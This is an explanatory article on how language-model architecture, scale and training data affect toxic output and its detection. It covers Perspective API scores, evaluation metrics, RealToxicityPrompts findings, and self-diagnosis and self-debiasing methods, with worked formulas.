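# How model architecture and scale affect toxicity detection and mitigation in language models

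## What toxicity scores measure and how language models are built

A language model is a computer program that estimates how probable words are, given other words in the text. Developers build one by adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until its predictions fit a very large collection of writing. Much of that writing comes from the web, where people insult and threaten one another, so the model can produce insults and threats too. A model that predicts abusive language well can also help moderators flag it or reword it. Researchers studying both uses often ask how far the results depend on a model's architecture (how its parts connect), its scale (how many parameters it has) or the text it learned from.

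### Toxicity, hate speech and harmful content

Most of the figures in this field rely on a definition from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that makes software for comment moderators. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. A comment can meet this definition without containing a slur or swear word or targeting a particular person. For example, "Only an idiot would write that" is toxic under this definition, but a calm argument for a repugnant policy may not be.

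The instructions for labelling Jigsaw's training data were looser than this definition. Raters could mark a comment toxic either because it was rude or because they expected it to make people leave the discussion, as *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out in its review of 241 papers that use or study Jigsaw's toxicity classifier.

Hate speech differs from toxicity because it depends on the target. The working definition in the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* covers communication that attacks or demeans a person or group because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or another identity factor, but international human rights law has no universal definition. "You drive like a moron" is toxic but isn't hate speech. A classifier that has learned to spot rudeness can easily miss hate speech that is politely worded, such as a claim that some ethnic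 group is fit only for manual labour.

Researchers define toxicity differently. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) treats hate speech as one form of toxic language, while *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) uses "toxic speech" to mean vulgar or profane text, whether or not it abuses anyone. A friendly message full of swearing is toxic under the second definition but probably not under Jigsaw's, so two studies of "toxicity detection" may be testing for different things.

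Harmful content is a broader category still, and includes text that isn't toxic, such as polite instructions for making nerve gas. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), from an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, sorts hazards into 13 categories, including hate, violent crimes, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of mass destruction. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes the consortium's later list of 12 hazards, which includes bad medical, legal or financial advice.

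Developers use guard models, classifiers that check a chatbot's prompts and responses, to detect this wider class of harm. In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found a strong correlation (0.78) between Jigsaw's toxicity scores and those of Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, on English text. Where the scores diverged most, Jigsaw's tool did better on explicit abuse and Llama Guard did better on subtly unsafe text, so a low toxicity score does not guarantee that text is safe.

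### Perspective API and its score

Jigsaw's classifier is Perspective API, a web service that scores texts sent by other programs. It has been free since its launch in 2017, but it is proprietary, so outsiders can query the model but cannot inspect it. It scores each text without the surrounding conversation or any information about who wrote it to whom. Besides toxicity, the service scores severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack and threat. Most published toxicity figures for generated text still depend on it, but it closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

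Perspective API has used different models over time. When *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) used the service, it scored text with a convolutional network, an older design that scans text through short windows. By the time Jain and colleagues ran their tests, it scored most languages with a transformer that works on characters.

A toxicity score runs from 0 to 1 and expresses likelihood. A score of 0.7 is usually read to mean that 7 in 10 readers would find the text toxic (*Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts*, 2025). The scores are based on the judgements of human raters, who under Jigsaw's guidelines chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) also followed these guidelines.

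Toxicity scores do not measure severity, so a crude but petty insult that every reader recognises can score close to 1, while a veiled threat that half of them notice can score 0.5. Reading a score of 0.7 to mean that 7 in 10 readers would find a comment toxic also needs some caution, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, unlike ordinary comment sections. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the score corresponds neither to the share of annotators who agree nor to how common toxic text is. Researchers choose a cut-off, and studies of generated text commonly count anything at 0.5 or above as toxic.

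### Three transformer designs

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every token's vector with information from other tokens, giving more weight to the most relevant ones. The main designs differ in which tokens each token can attend to and in what developers train the model to predict.

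In an encoder-only model, every token attends to all the others, on both sides. The standard example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). Developers train it by hiding some of the tokens, 15% according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), and having it predict them from the text on both sides. In "You are a complete ___, and everyone here knows it", the words after the gap help as much as the words before it. This design suits the analysis of finished text but is poorly suited to writing, because the words to the right don't exist yet when a sentence is unfinished.

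A decoder-only model, such as GPT, Llama or Qwen, restricts each token to itself and the tokens before it. The training task is to predict the next token at every position, which amounts to factoring the probability of a whole text into a chain:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

To generate text, the software samples a token from the predicted probabilities, appends it and repeats. The vector for each token therefore depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "Go back to where you came from, the bakery had better bread", the vectors for the first half contain no information about the bakery, and only the vectors for later tokens combine the two halves.

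An encoder-decoder model combines the two arrangements. Its encoder processes the input in both directions, and its decoder writes the output from left to right. Each output token attends to the output so far and, through cross-attention, to the whole encoded input. Google's T5 is the usual example. It was trained to write out short runs of tokens that had been removed from a text.

These pairings of design and training task are conventions. The Google DeepMind researcher Yi Tay explains in *What happened to BERT & T5?* that a decoder-only model can be trained to fill gaps, and an encoder-decoder to predict ordinary text. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) also describes hybrids called prefix models, which are decoders in which each token can also draw on the whole of an opening passage. So comparing BERT with GPT means changing both the attention pattern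 and the training task, and usually the data and model size as well.

Parameter counts are also a poor way to compare models with different designs. Tay notes that an encoder-decoder with 2N parameters needs about as much computation as a decoder-only model with N, since the input goes through one half of the network and the output through the other. Training tasks also differ in how much feedback they give the model, since gap-filling gives feedback only on the hidden tokens, while next-token prediction gives it on nearly every token.

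### How each design classifies a sentence

Suppose a moderator wants to know whether "Nobody wants you here" is toxic. With an encoder-only model the normal route is a classification head, a small extra layer on top of the network. The encoder turns the sentence into a single vector *h*, and the head computes

$$p(\text{toxic})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training on labelled comments. Devlin and colleagues needed only one such added layer to adapt BERT to a new task. A decoder-only model can carry a head too. Developers then usually attach it to the last token, the only one that has attended to the entire sentence.

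An encoder-decoder model can classify a sentence by generating text. The encoder processes the sentence, and the decoder writes a label such as "toxic" or "neutral". One network can then handle many tasks without a separate head for each. However, the label alone doesn't indicate how confident the model is, and the decoder may write something that is neither label.

The remaining method takes the answer from the probabilities. The user puts the sentence into a prompt, adds a question such as "Is this comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable?", and looks up how likely the model makes "yes" and "no" as the next token. The score is

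$$p(\text{toxic})=\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes})+p(\text{no})}$$

If "yes" has a probability of 0.12 and "no" 0.03, the score is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.03) = 0.8. The remaining 0.85 belongs to words that do not answer the question, so it is ignored. Using this method to ask a language model about an unwanted property of a text is called self-diagnosis. It needs no labelled examples, though the result can change with the wording of the question. It is also a poor fit for models that have only learned to fill gaps in text. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (Wang et al., 2022) excluded such models from its tests of prompting straight after pretraining because early checks had shown them to be unsuitable.

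### Pretraining, fine-tuning and alignment

The gap-filling and token prediction described above happen in pretraining, the long first stage of training. Pretraining needs no human labels because the correct answers come from the text itself. It produces a base model, which continues text in the style of its training data, so an abusive opening tends to get an abusive continuation.

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of one task, such as several thousand labeled comments. It turns a general model into a toxicity detector by adjusting the parameters learned in pretraining.

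Alignment is a more general kind of further training, meant to make a model follow instructions and avoid harmful output. Jain and colleagues distinguish two forms. In instruction tuning, the model learns from requests paired with good answers. In preference tuning, it learns from judgements by people or another model about which of several answers is better. An aligned model may decline to continue an abusive opening.

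Comparing models of different sizes means little unless their stage of training is reported. If a small base model produces more toxic text than a large aligned one, the difference could come from the alignment alone. Companies may also add filters to their public chatbots. Jain and colleagues tested models without such filters, so the same prompts could produce less toxic text in a commercial product.

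### Detecting, avoiding and rewriting toxic text

*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) sorts the field's datasets by task, and each task has its own definition of success. The tasks are classifying toxic text, continuing a prompt without toxicity, and rewriting a toxic sentence as a neutral one.

A detector should flag toxic texts and no others. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic, recall is the share of toxic texts that are flagged, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If 80 of 1,000 comments are toxic and a detector flags 100 comments, 60 of them correctly, its precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is about 0.67. Accuracy would be misleading here because a detector that flagged nothing would be right 92% of the time. Another common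 measure, AUC, doesn't require choosing a cut-off score for flagging. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one.

Evaluators of systems that rewrite toxic text check whether a classifier labels the new sentence non-toxic, how close its meaning is to the original, and whether it is fluent. Measuring toxicity alone is not enough, because a system that replaced every insult with "Have a nice day" would be non-toxic but useless. Some evaluators multiply the three scores, so a low score on any one makes the combined score low.

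Three datasets come up repeatedly. To build RealToxicityPrompts, Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from English web pages, in equal numbers from four bands of toxicity score, and cut each in half. A model continues the first half, and Perspective API scores the continuation.

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) tests detectors on abuse that contains no obvious bad words. It consists of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, written by the language model GPT-3. Half are toxic and half are benign, and 98.2% contain no slur or profanity.

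CivilComments contains 1.8 million real comments from English-language news sites. At least ten people rated each comment, and its label is the fraction of them who found it toxic. Raters also marked which identities 450,000 of the comments mention. Borkan and colleagues found that 8% of all comments were toxic, compared with 28% of those that mention homosexuality.

### Scoring what a model writes

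A language model draws its words at random from the probabilities it computes, so one prompt can yield a harmless continuation on one attempt and a vicious one on the next. Evaluators therefore take several continuations per prompt. Let there be *N* prompts and *K* continuations of each, and let *s*<sub>ij</sub> be the toxicity score of continuation *j* of prompt *i*. Expected maximum toxicity takes the worst continuation of every prompt and averages:

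$$\text{EMT}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{1\le j\le K}s_{ij}$$

Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation at or above 0.5:

$$\text{TP}=\frac{1}{N}\,\Big|\{\,i:\max_{1\le j\le K}s_{ij}\ge 0.5\,\}\Big|$$

Average toxicity is the mean over everything:

$$\text{AT}=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{ij}$$

If a model writes three continuations for each of two prompts, and they score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 for the first prompt and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 for the second, expected maximum toxicity is 0.65, toxicity probability is 0.5 and average toxicity is 0.3, so the same six texts look bad or fairly mild depending on the formula.

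The number of continuations per prompt matters even more. If 2% of a model's continuations are toxic, whatever the prompt, the chance that 25 independent samples are all clean is 0.98 to the power of 25, or about 0.60, so about 40% of prompts yield at least one toxic text. For the same model, the figure is 18% with 10 samples and 87% with 100. Gehman and colleagues drew 25 samples per prompt and Jain and colleagues drew 10, so their toxicity probabilities are not directly comparable, and a toxicity probability cannot be interpreted without the number of samples. Expected maximum toxicity also rises with the number of samples, whereas more samples make the estimate of average toxicity more precise without systematically raising it.

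The 2% is a realistic order of magnitude. In tests by Gehman and colleagues, GPT-2 writing without a prompt had a 0.33 probability of producing at least one toxic text in 25 samples, or roughly 1.6% per text.

Real prompts vary in how provocative they are, which lowers the 40%. Suppose a tenth of the prompts each had a 20% chance of a toxic continuation and the rest never produced any. The overall rate would still be 2%, but only about 10% of prompts would yield a toxic text in 25 samples. Two models with the same average rate can therefore have very different toxicity probabilities, and both numbers are needed to distinguish a model that is occasionally toxic on any prompt from one that is often toxic on a few.

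The length of a continuation also affects its toxicity score, because longer text has more room for an offensive phrase. Gehman and colleagues stopped each continuation at 20 tokens, while Jain and colleagues allowed 512. Jain and colleagues suspected that one small model they tested, bloomz-560m, had low toxicity scores partly because it wrote very little. Its continuations averaged 96 characters, against 524 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

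## Two explanations of toxic output: model size and training data

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers gave two main explanations for the toxic text that base models write. One is that larger models write more of it because they fit web text more closely, including the small part that is abusive. The other is that toxicity comes from the training data and model size matters little. These explanations overlap, and some evidence supports both.

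### The warning about ever larger models

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known warning about size in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They used "size" to mean both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, which had grown together. BERT (2019) had 340 million parameters and 16 GB of training text, while Google's Switch-C (2021) had 1.57 trillion parameters and 745 GB.

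Bender and colleagues start their argument with the training data. Developers who want hundreds of gigabytes of text have to take it from the web more or less as they find it, and some people write far more of the web than others. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men. Nobody can read a corpus that large, so developers don't know what is in it, a problem Bender and colleagues call documentation debt. A model trained on the corpus reproduces the abusive language in it and may amplify it. People then post the model's output online, where developers collect it to train the next model.

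Bender and colleagues also doubted that crude filters would help. The developers of one large corpus discarded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words. Most of these words concern sex, so the filter also discarded pages by and for LGBTQ people.

Bender and colleagues ran no toxicity experiments of their own and cited RealToxicityPrompts as evidence that models produce abusive language. They wrote that very large models fit their training data "very closely", but their example was the leaking of personal information, which attackers can extract more easily from larger models. Most of their argument concerns developers who collect more text than they can check. A small model trained on the same text would have the same problem, so the argument gives only an indirect reason to expect extra parameters alone to make output more toxic.

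### Toxicity scores that rise with size

More direct evidence came from families of models, in which one developer trains several sizes in much the same way. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, tested eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They wrote 40 questions on sensitive topics such as violence, injustice and beauty standards, and collected three answers to each question from every model. They averaged the Perspective API scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, threat and insult. The largest base model had the highest mean score. The test was small, with only 120 answers per model, and the averaged score isn't comparable with the toxicity figures in other studies.

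Solaiman and Dennison also found that the high score was easy to change. They fine-tuned each model on just 80 questions with answers that reflected a chosen set of values, such as opposition to violence and discrimination, and the largest model then had the lowest score. As a control, they fine-tuned other copies on 100 extracts from books and Wikipedia, not picked for any particular viewpoint. These copies scored between the original models and those fine-tuned on the chosen values. Fine-tuning on ordinary edited prose therefore lowered toxicity somewhat, as the training-data explanation would predict.

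At Anthropic, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, ran a larger test on a family of models with up to 52 billion parameters. They drew 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, half of them toxic, and sampled 25 responses to each prompt from every model. They then fitted a linear regression, which in symbols is

$$s=\alpha+\beta_{m}+\gamma t+\varepsilon$$

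Here *s* is the toxicity score of one response, α is a baseline, and β<sub>m</sub> is a separate constant for each model size. *t* is 1 for a toxic prompt and 0 otherwise, and ε is the variation not explained by the other terms. Because each size has its own constant, the regression does not assume that toxicity rises with size, but the constants did rise smoothly and significantly. All the models received the same prompts, so the differences between the constants equal the differences in average toxicity.

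The regression has no term for an interaction between size and prompt, so its estimate of the effect of size is the same for toxic and harmless prompts. It therefore can't separate a general rise in toxicity from a growing tendency to respond to toxic prompts with toxic text. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes the second pattern in DeepMind's Gopher models. Half the prompts in the sample were toxic, compared with about 22% in RealToxicityPrompts as a whole, so such a tendency would strongly affect the result.

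Ganguli and colleagues gave three caveats. They did not know how much the rise would matter to human readers. Automatic detectors can be biased against some minority groups. They had also used an open-source detector instead of Perspective API, although they believed the two were similar.

In 2023, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues reported in *LLaMA* that toxicity rose with model size in Meta's first Llama family. For each prompt in RealToxicityPrompts, they generated one continuation, always choosing the most probable next token. Average toxicity was 0.106 for the model with 7 billion parameters, 0.104 for 13 billion, 0.107 for 33 billion and 0.128 for 65 billion. When they put a request for a polite, respectful and unbiased continuation before each prompt, the averages were 0.081, 0.095, 0.087 and 0.141, in the same order.

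Nearly all of the increase on the plain prompts occurs between the two largest models. The polite request lowered toxicity in the three smaller models and raised it in the largest, which is hard to explain by imitation of web text alone. Meta also trained the two smaller models on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Touvron and colleagues suggested that the link between size and toxicity might hold only within a family of models, because models of very different sizes from different families can have similar scores.

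### Unwanted imitation

In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) collected tasks on which language models do worse as they get better at predicting text. They ran a public contest for such tasks and gave prizes to 11 of the 99 submissions. They proposed four causes for the declines, and one of them, unwanted imitation, covers toxic output. Some of the human-written training text is mistaken, prejudiced or abusive, and a model has to predict it along with the rest. Larger models are better at predicting patterns in general, so they should also be better at predicting the undesirable ones.

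The reasoning can be made more exact. If *p* is the probability distribution of the training text and *q* is the distribution that the model has learned, the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is

$$L(q)=H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first term is the unpredictability of the text, which no model can reduce. The second term measures how far the model's distribution is from the text's, and it is zero only when the two are identical. It is usually smaller for larger models. Toxic passages are rare, so mistakes in predicting them add little to the loss. A small model can therefore do fairly well without learning them, while a larger one has spare capacity to learn them.

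This argument also assumes that small models produce toxic text less often than it appears in their training data. If a small model produced it more often, closer imitation would make the model less toxic. Even on this account, the training data limit how toxic a larger model can become. If 4% of the passages in a corpus are toxic, a perfect imitator writing without a prompt would produce toxic passages 4% of the time, and adding parameters would not raise that rate.

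Given a prompt, a model imitates what usually follows text of that kind. McKenzie and colleagues describe a parallel in programming, where models wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs than when it was clean, and this difference grew with model size. Buggy code probably tends to precede more buggy code in the training data, just as insults tend to precede more insults.

McKenzie and colleagues attributed only one prize-winning task to unwanted imitation, and it does not involve toxicity. The task tests a form of inference that people often get wrong, such as "If it is raining, then the street is wet. The street is not wet. Therefore, it is not raining." In most model families, small models nearly always accepted the valid conclusion, while large ones nearly always rejected it. But the correct answer to every question was "Yes", so a general bias towards one answer could produce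 the same result. GPT-4 later answered almost all the questions correctly, which suggests that such a trend can reverse.

McKenzie and colleagues did no new test of toxicity and relied on Solaiman and Dennison's GPT-3 results. By a "larger" model they meant one trained with more computation, whether from more parameters or more text. Unwanted imitation is a plausible explanation for the rising scores, but their work doesn't show that the number of parameters is responsible.

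### The evidence from RealToxicityPrompts

The main evidence for the training-data explanation predates these measurements and comes from Gehman and colleagues. They took their prompts from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training corpus with about 8 million documents that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a popularity score of at least 3. The researchers removed very short, very long and non-English sentences, then used half of each remaining sentence as a prompt. This gave them 21,744 toxic and 77,272 non-toxic prompts, averaging about 12 tokens.

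The dataset draws equally from the four toxicity bands, so toxic sentences are far more common in it than on the web. Toxicity was also usually confined to one half of a sentence, so many harmless-looking prompts were the first half of a sentence that ended in abuse.

Gehman and colleagues tested four models, including CTRL, which was trained on documents tagged by source. A user can steer CTRL by choosing a tag, so they ran it once with the tag for web links and once with the tag for Wikipedia. They called the Wikipedia setup CTRL-Wiki and at one point described it as trained only on Wikipedia, but it is the same model with the same mixed training data.

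| Model | Parameters | Training text | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 117 million | Books | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | Web pages linked from Reddit | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | Web pages, books, Wikipedia | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| CTRL | 1.63 billion | Mixed, with the web tag | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
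| CTRL-Wiki | 1.63 billion | Mixed, with the Wikipedia tag | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.82 |

Before the tests with prompts, each model wrote 10,000 short passages without a prompt. Repeated random draws from these passages gave an estimate of expected maximum toxicity, which for GPT-2 was 0.65 at 100 passages. All five set-ups passed 0.5 within 100 passages, and most passed 0.9 within 1,000.

Two of the comparisons help separate the effect of model size from that of training data. GPT-3 has about 1,400 times as many parameters as GPT-2, but its unprompted toxicity was about the same. Gehman and colleagues suggested that this was because OpenAI had designed GPT-3's training data to resemble GPT-2's. GPT-1 and GPT-2 are almost the same size but were trained on different text, and GPT-1 was more toxic. GPT-1 was trained on about 7,000 books, and in a sample of 100,000 sentences from them, 9.1% were toxic.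 In GPT-2's corpus, 4.3% of documents were toxic, but a percentage of documents is not strictly comparable with a percentage of sentences.

CTRL-Wiki had significantly lower unprompted toxicity than the others. This shows that steering a model towards a cleaner source can make its text less toxic, but it doesn't test what happens when developers train a model on that source alone. With prompts, most of the advantage disappeared. Even after a non-toxic prompt, CTRL-Wiki had a 0.44 probability of producing at least one toxic text in 25 attempts, against 0.50 for the same model with the web tag. For 1,225 of the prompts, all five set-ups produced a continuation that scored at least 0.9. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, while others ended in an open quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of".

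Gehman and colleagues also compared two sizes of GPT-2 trained on the same corpus, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. They found that both had a toxicity probability of 0.47 after non-toxic prompts and concluded that size had a minor effect. Without prompts, however, toxicity probability rose from 0.33 in the smaller model to 0.45 in the larger. This is closer to what the size explanation predicts, but one pair of models can't settle the question.

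The best evidence for the training-data explanation comes from an experiment by Gehman and colleagues. They continued pretraining one copy of the small GPT-2 on about 150,000 documents from the least toxic 2% of OpenWebText, and another copy on a similar number from the most toxic 2%. Unprompted toxicity probability fell from 0.33 to 0.09 in the first copy and rose to 0.93 in the second. After non-toxic prompts, it was 0.48 for the original model, 0.23 for the first copy and 0.77 for the second.

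The models had the same architecture and number of parameters, and they predicted ordinary web text almost equally well. On held-out pages from GPT-2's corpus, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 18.57 for the first copy and 18.53 for the second. The overall quality of a model's predictions is therefore a poor guide to how toxic it is, which weakens any version of the size explanation that treats toxicity as a by-product of better prediction.

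However, Perspective API both selected the documents for retraining and scored the results. If it wrongly associates some group's way of writing with toxicity, a model could lower its score by avoiding that style. The tool was also somewhat less reliable on machine-written text. When three of the authors judged 100 samples, they agreed with it on 80% of GPT-2's output, compared with 88% of documents from the web.

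### Toxic and unreliable sources in the training data

Gehman and colleagues next searched the training corpora for the source of the toxicity. They classified 2.1% of the documents in OpenWebText as toxic, and 4.3% of those in WebText, GPT-2's original training corpus. OpenAI had already tried to keep offensive material out of WebText by blocking certain subreddits (Reddit's topic forums).

WebText, GPT-2's training data, doesn't record where its documents came from, but at least 2.3 million of them also appear in OpenWebText, which does. Of these, at least 272,000 came from news sites with low or mixed ratings for factual reliability, and at least 63,000 had been linked on subreddits that Reddit later banned or quarantined (hid from ordinary browsing). Users had shared at least 40,000 of GPT-2's training documents on the quarantined forum The_Donald and 4,000 on the banned forum WhiteRights.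 The true totals are probably higher, since Gehman and colleagues could trace only part of the corpus.

Unreliable news sites had a larger share of toxic documents, though the correlation was moderate (−0.35 between reliability and the toxic share). Many documents from these sites and forums are not toxic, and the counts do not link any particular document to GPT-2's output. They show that the training data contained a lot of toxic text. The retraining experiment is better evidence that training data affects a model's output.

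### Where the explanations conflict

By 2023 the published results on model size conflicted, and Jain and colleagues still described the evidence as limited a year later. This was partly because most comparisons changed size and training data together. Two comparisons would separate the explanations, one changing only size and the other changing only data.

The first test compares a small model and a large one trained on the same text, for the same number of tokens and without alignment. The size explanation predicts that the large model will be more toxic, at least until it matches the corpus's rate of toxicity, while the data explanation predicts little or no difference. Model families such as Pythia, whose developers trained every size on the same text in the same order, make this test possible.

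In the second comparison, the models are the same size, but one is trained on heated forum arguments and the other on an encyclopedia. The data explanation predicts that the forum model will be clearly more toxic. None of the researchers who warned about size claimed that only size matters, which would imply that the two models score the same. Unwanted imitation also implies that the forum model will be more toxic, so experiments that filter the training data can decide between the two explanations only if they use several model sizes. The gap between the two models should widen as both grow if imitation improves with size, but stay about the same if only the data matter.

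## The case that larger models can recognise and restrain their own toxic text

A model has to learn what distinguishes abusive text from other text before it can imitate it closely. Several researchers have therefore argued that larger models are better at recognising toxic text, including their own, and produce less of it when asked to. Solaiman and Dennison's results for GPT-3 fit this argument, since the largest model had the highest toxicity score before they fine-tuned it on 80 examples and the lowest afterwards.

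### Asking a model to judge text

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, asked base models whether a text had an unwanted property, without giving them any labelled examples. They called this self-diagnosis. Each prompt contained the text in quotation marks, then a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?" and the word "Answer:". The text's score was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". They classified a text as having the property if its score reached a cut-off, which they set using 2,000 separate texts. A model biased towards "Yes" could therefore still do well, as long as it gave higher scores to the texts that had the property.

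Schick and colleagues tested six properties that Perspective API scores: toxicity, severe toxicity, sexually explicit language, threats, profanity and identity attacks. They used sentences written by GPT-2 and published with RealToxicityPrompts. For each property, they took the 10,000 sentences with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and labelled a sentence positive if its score was above 0.5. This selection leaves out many borderline cases, so the same models would probably make more mistakes on ordinary comments.

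Accuracy rose with size. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance on any of the six properties. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 72.7% accuracy, and its scores correlated with Perspective API's at 0.51. The largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, averaged 87.3%, with a correlation of 0.74.

These figures don't show that T5's encoder-decoder architecture is better at recognising toxicity. The largest T5 has about seven times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, and even the smaller T5 in the test, with 2.8 billion, is bigger than any GPT-2. Google also trained T5 on different text and taught it to fill gaps instead of predicting the next token. The toxicity labels come from Perspective API, so a model that shared Perspective's mistakes would score higher than one that avoided them. T5 classified sentences generated by GPT-2, so its result concerns toxic machine-written text in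 general rather than its own output.

The wording of the question mattered, though mostly for small models. Replacing "Yes" and "No" with "true" and "false" made little difference. Removing the words "Question:" and "Answer:" severely reduced the accuracy of almost every model, though larger models remained more accurate. When the question asked only about "toxic language", without a definition, small models fell to chance while larger ones still did reasonably well. Both T5 models did best with Perspective API's own definition of toxicity, as expected, since Perspective API also supplied the labels.

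DeepMind's test of its Gopher models avoids two of these problems, because the models share an architecture and a training corpus, and the test used CivilComments, whose labels come from people. The researchers asked a similar yes-or-no question but used few-shot prompting, putting labelled examples, half of them toxic, before the question. On 10,000 comments, the smaller models performed at or below chance (an AUC of 0.5). The largest, with 280 billion parameters, reached an AUC of about 0.76 with 20 examples. This is good evidence that recognition improves with size, although the largest model still performed well below classifiers trained for the task.

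### Turning recognition into restraint

A developer could use self-diagnosis as a filter, by having a model write several continuations and discarding the ones it judges toxic. Suppose a share *t* of the continuations are toxic, and the model judges both toxic and harmless text correctly with probability *a*. Among the continuations that pass the filter, the toxic share is

$$\frac{t(1-a)}{t(1-a)+(1-t)a}$$

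If 60% of continuations are toxic, the filter leaves that share unchanged when its accuracy is no better than chance. It lowers the share to 36% with GPT-2 XL's accuracy and to 18% with the largest T5's. Real results would probably be worse, because those accuracies were measured on clear-cut sentences. Schick and colleagues considered filtering inefficient, and it can't help if a model writes only toxic continuations.

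Their own method, self-debiasing, changes the probability of each word before the model writes it. The software computes the next-word probabilities for the prompt alone, and again with an introduction that invites the unwanted text, such as "The following text contains a threat:". For each word *w*, it takes the difference:

$$\Delta(w)=p_M(w\mid x)-p_M(w\mid \mathrm{sdb}(x,y))$$

Here *p*<sub>M</sub> is the probability that the model gives to the next word, *x* is the prompt, *y* is the description of the unwanted property, and sdb(*x*, *y*) is the prompt with the introduction in front. If the difference is negative, the introduction has made the word more probable, which suggests that the word suits toxic text. The software then lowers its probability:

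$$\tilde p(w\mid x)\propto\alpha(\Delta(w))\,p_M(w\mid x),\qquad \alpha(\Delta)=\begin{cases}1 & \Delta\ge 0\\ e^{\lambda\Delta} & \Delta<0\end{cases}$$

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. In their experiments, Schick and colleagues kept the factor α at or above 0.01 to prevent some probabilities from being rounded to zero.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that the prompt is "My neighbour is a" and that only three words can follow.

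| Word | Probability, prompt alone | Probability with the introduction | Δ | Factor α at λ = 10 | New probability at λ = 10 | New probability at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| teacher | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.990 |
| liar | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.006 |
| moron | 0.20 | 0.45 | −0.25 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

At λ = 10, multiplying each original probability by its factor gives 0.50, 0.18 and 0.016. Dividing these by their sum, about 0.70, gives the new probabilities. At λ = 100, both "liar" and "moron" reach the minimum factor of 0.01. "Liar" almost disappears, although the introduction had raised its probability only from 0.30 to 0.35. Schick and colleagues acknowledged that the method often suppresses harmless words in this way.

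The formula can also penalise rare words too little, because it uses the difference between the probabilities rather than their ratio. If the introduction raises a slur's probability tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, the difference is −0.009. At λ = 10, the factor is 0.91, so the slur loses only 9% of its weight.

Schick and colleagues avoided asking directly for non-toxic text because language models of the time often handled negation badly. Such a request would also change the subject, since a sentence introduced as "not racist" is likely to involve race. Self-debiasing leaves the relative probabilities of all unpenalised words unchanged.

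They tried the method on GPT-2 XL with the 1,225 prompts that had drawn highly toxic text from all five set-ups Gehman and colleagues tested without detoxification. The share of toxic continuations fell from 61.1% to 45.7% at λ = 10 and to 29.5% at λ = 100. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 17.5 to 17.6 and 21.4 respectively, so the stronger setting made the model's predictions somewhat worse. Crowdworkers judged continuations of 100 of the prompts and found 39.0% of the ordinary ones toxic, compared with 19.7% of those written with the stronger setting. Perspective API's figures were 69% and 31%, a similar proportional reduction. The crowdworkers also rated the self-debiased text as slightly more fluent.

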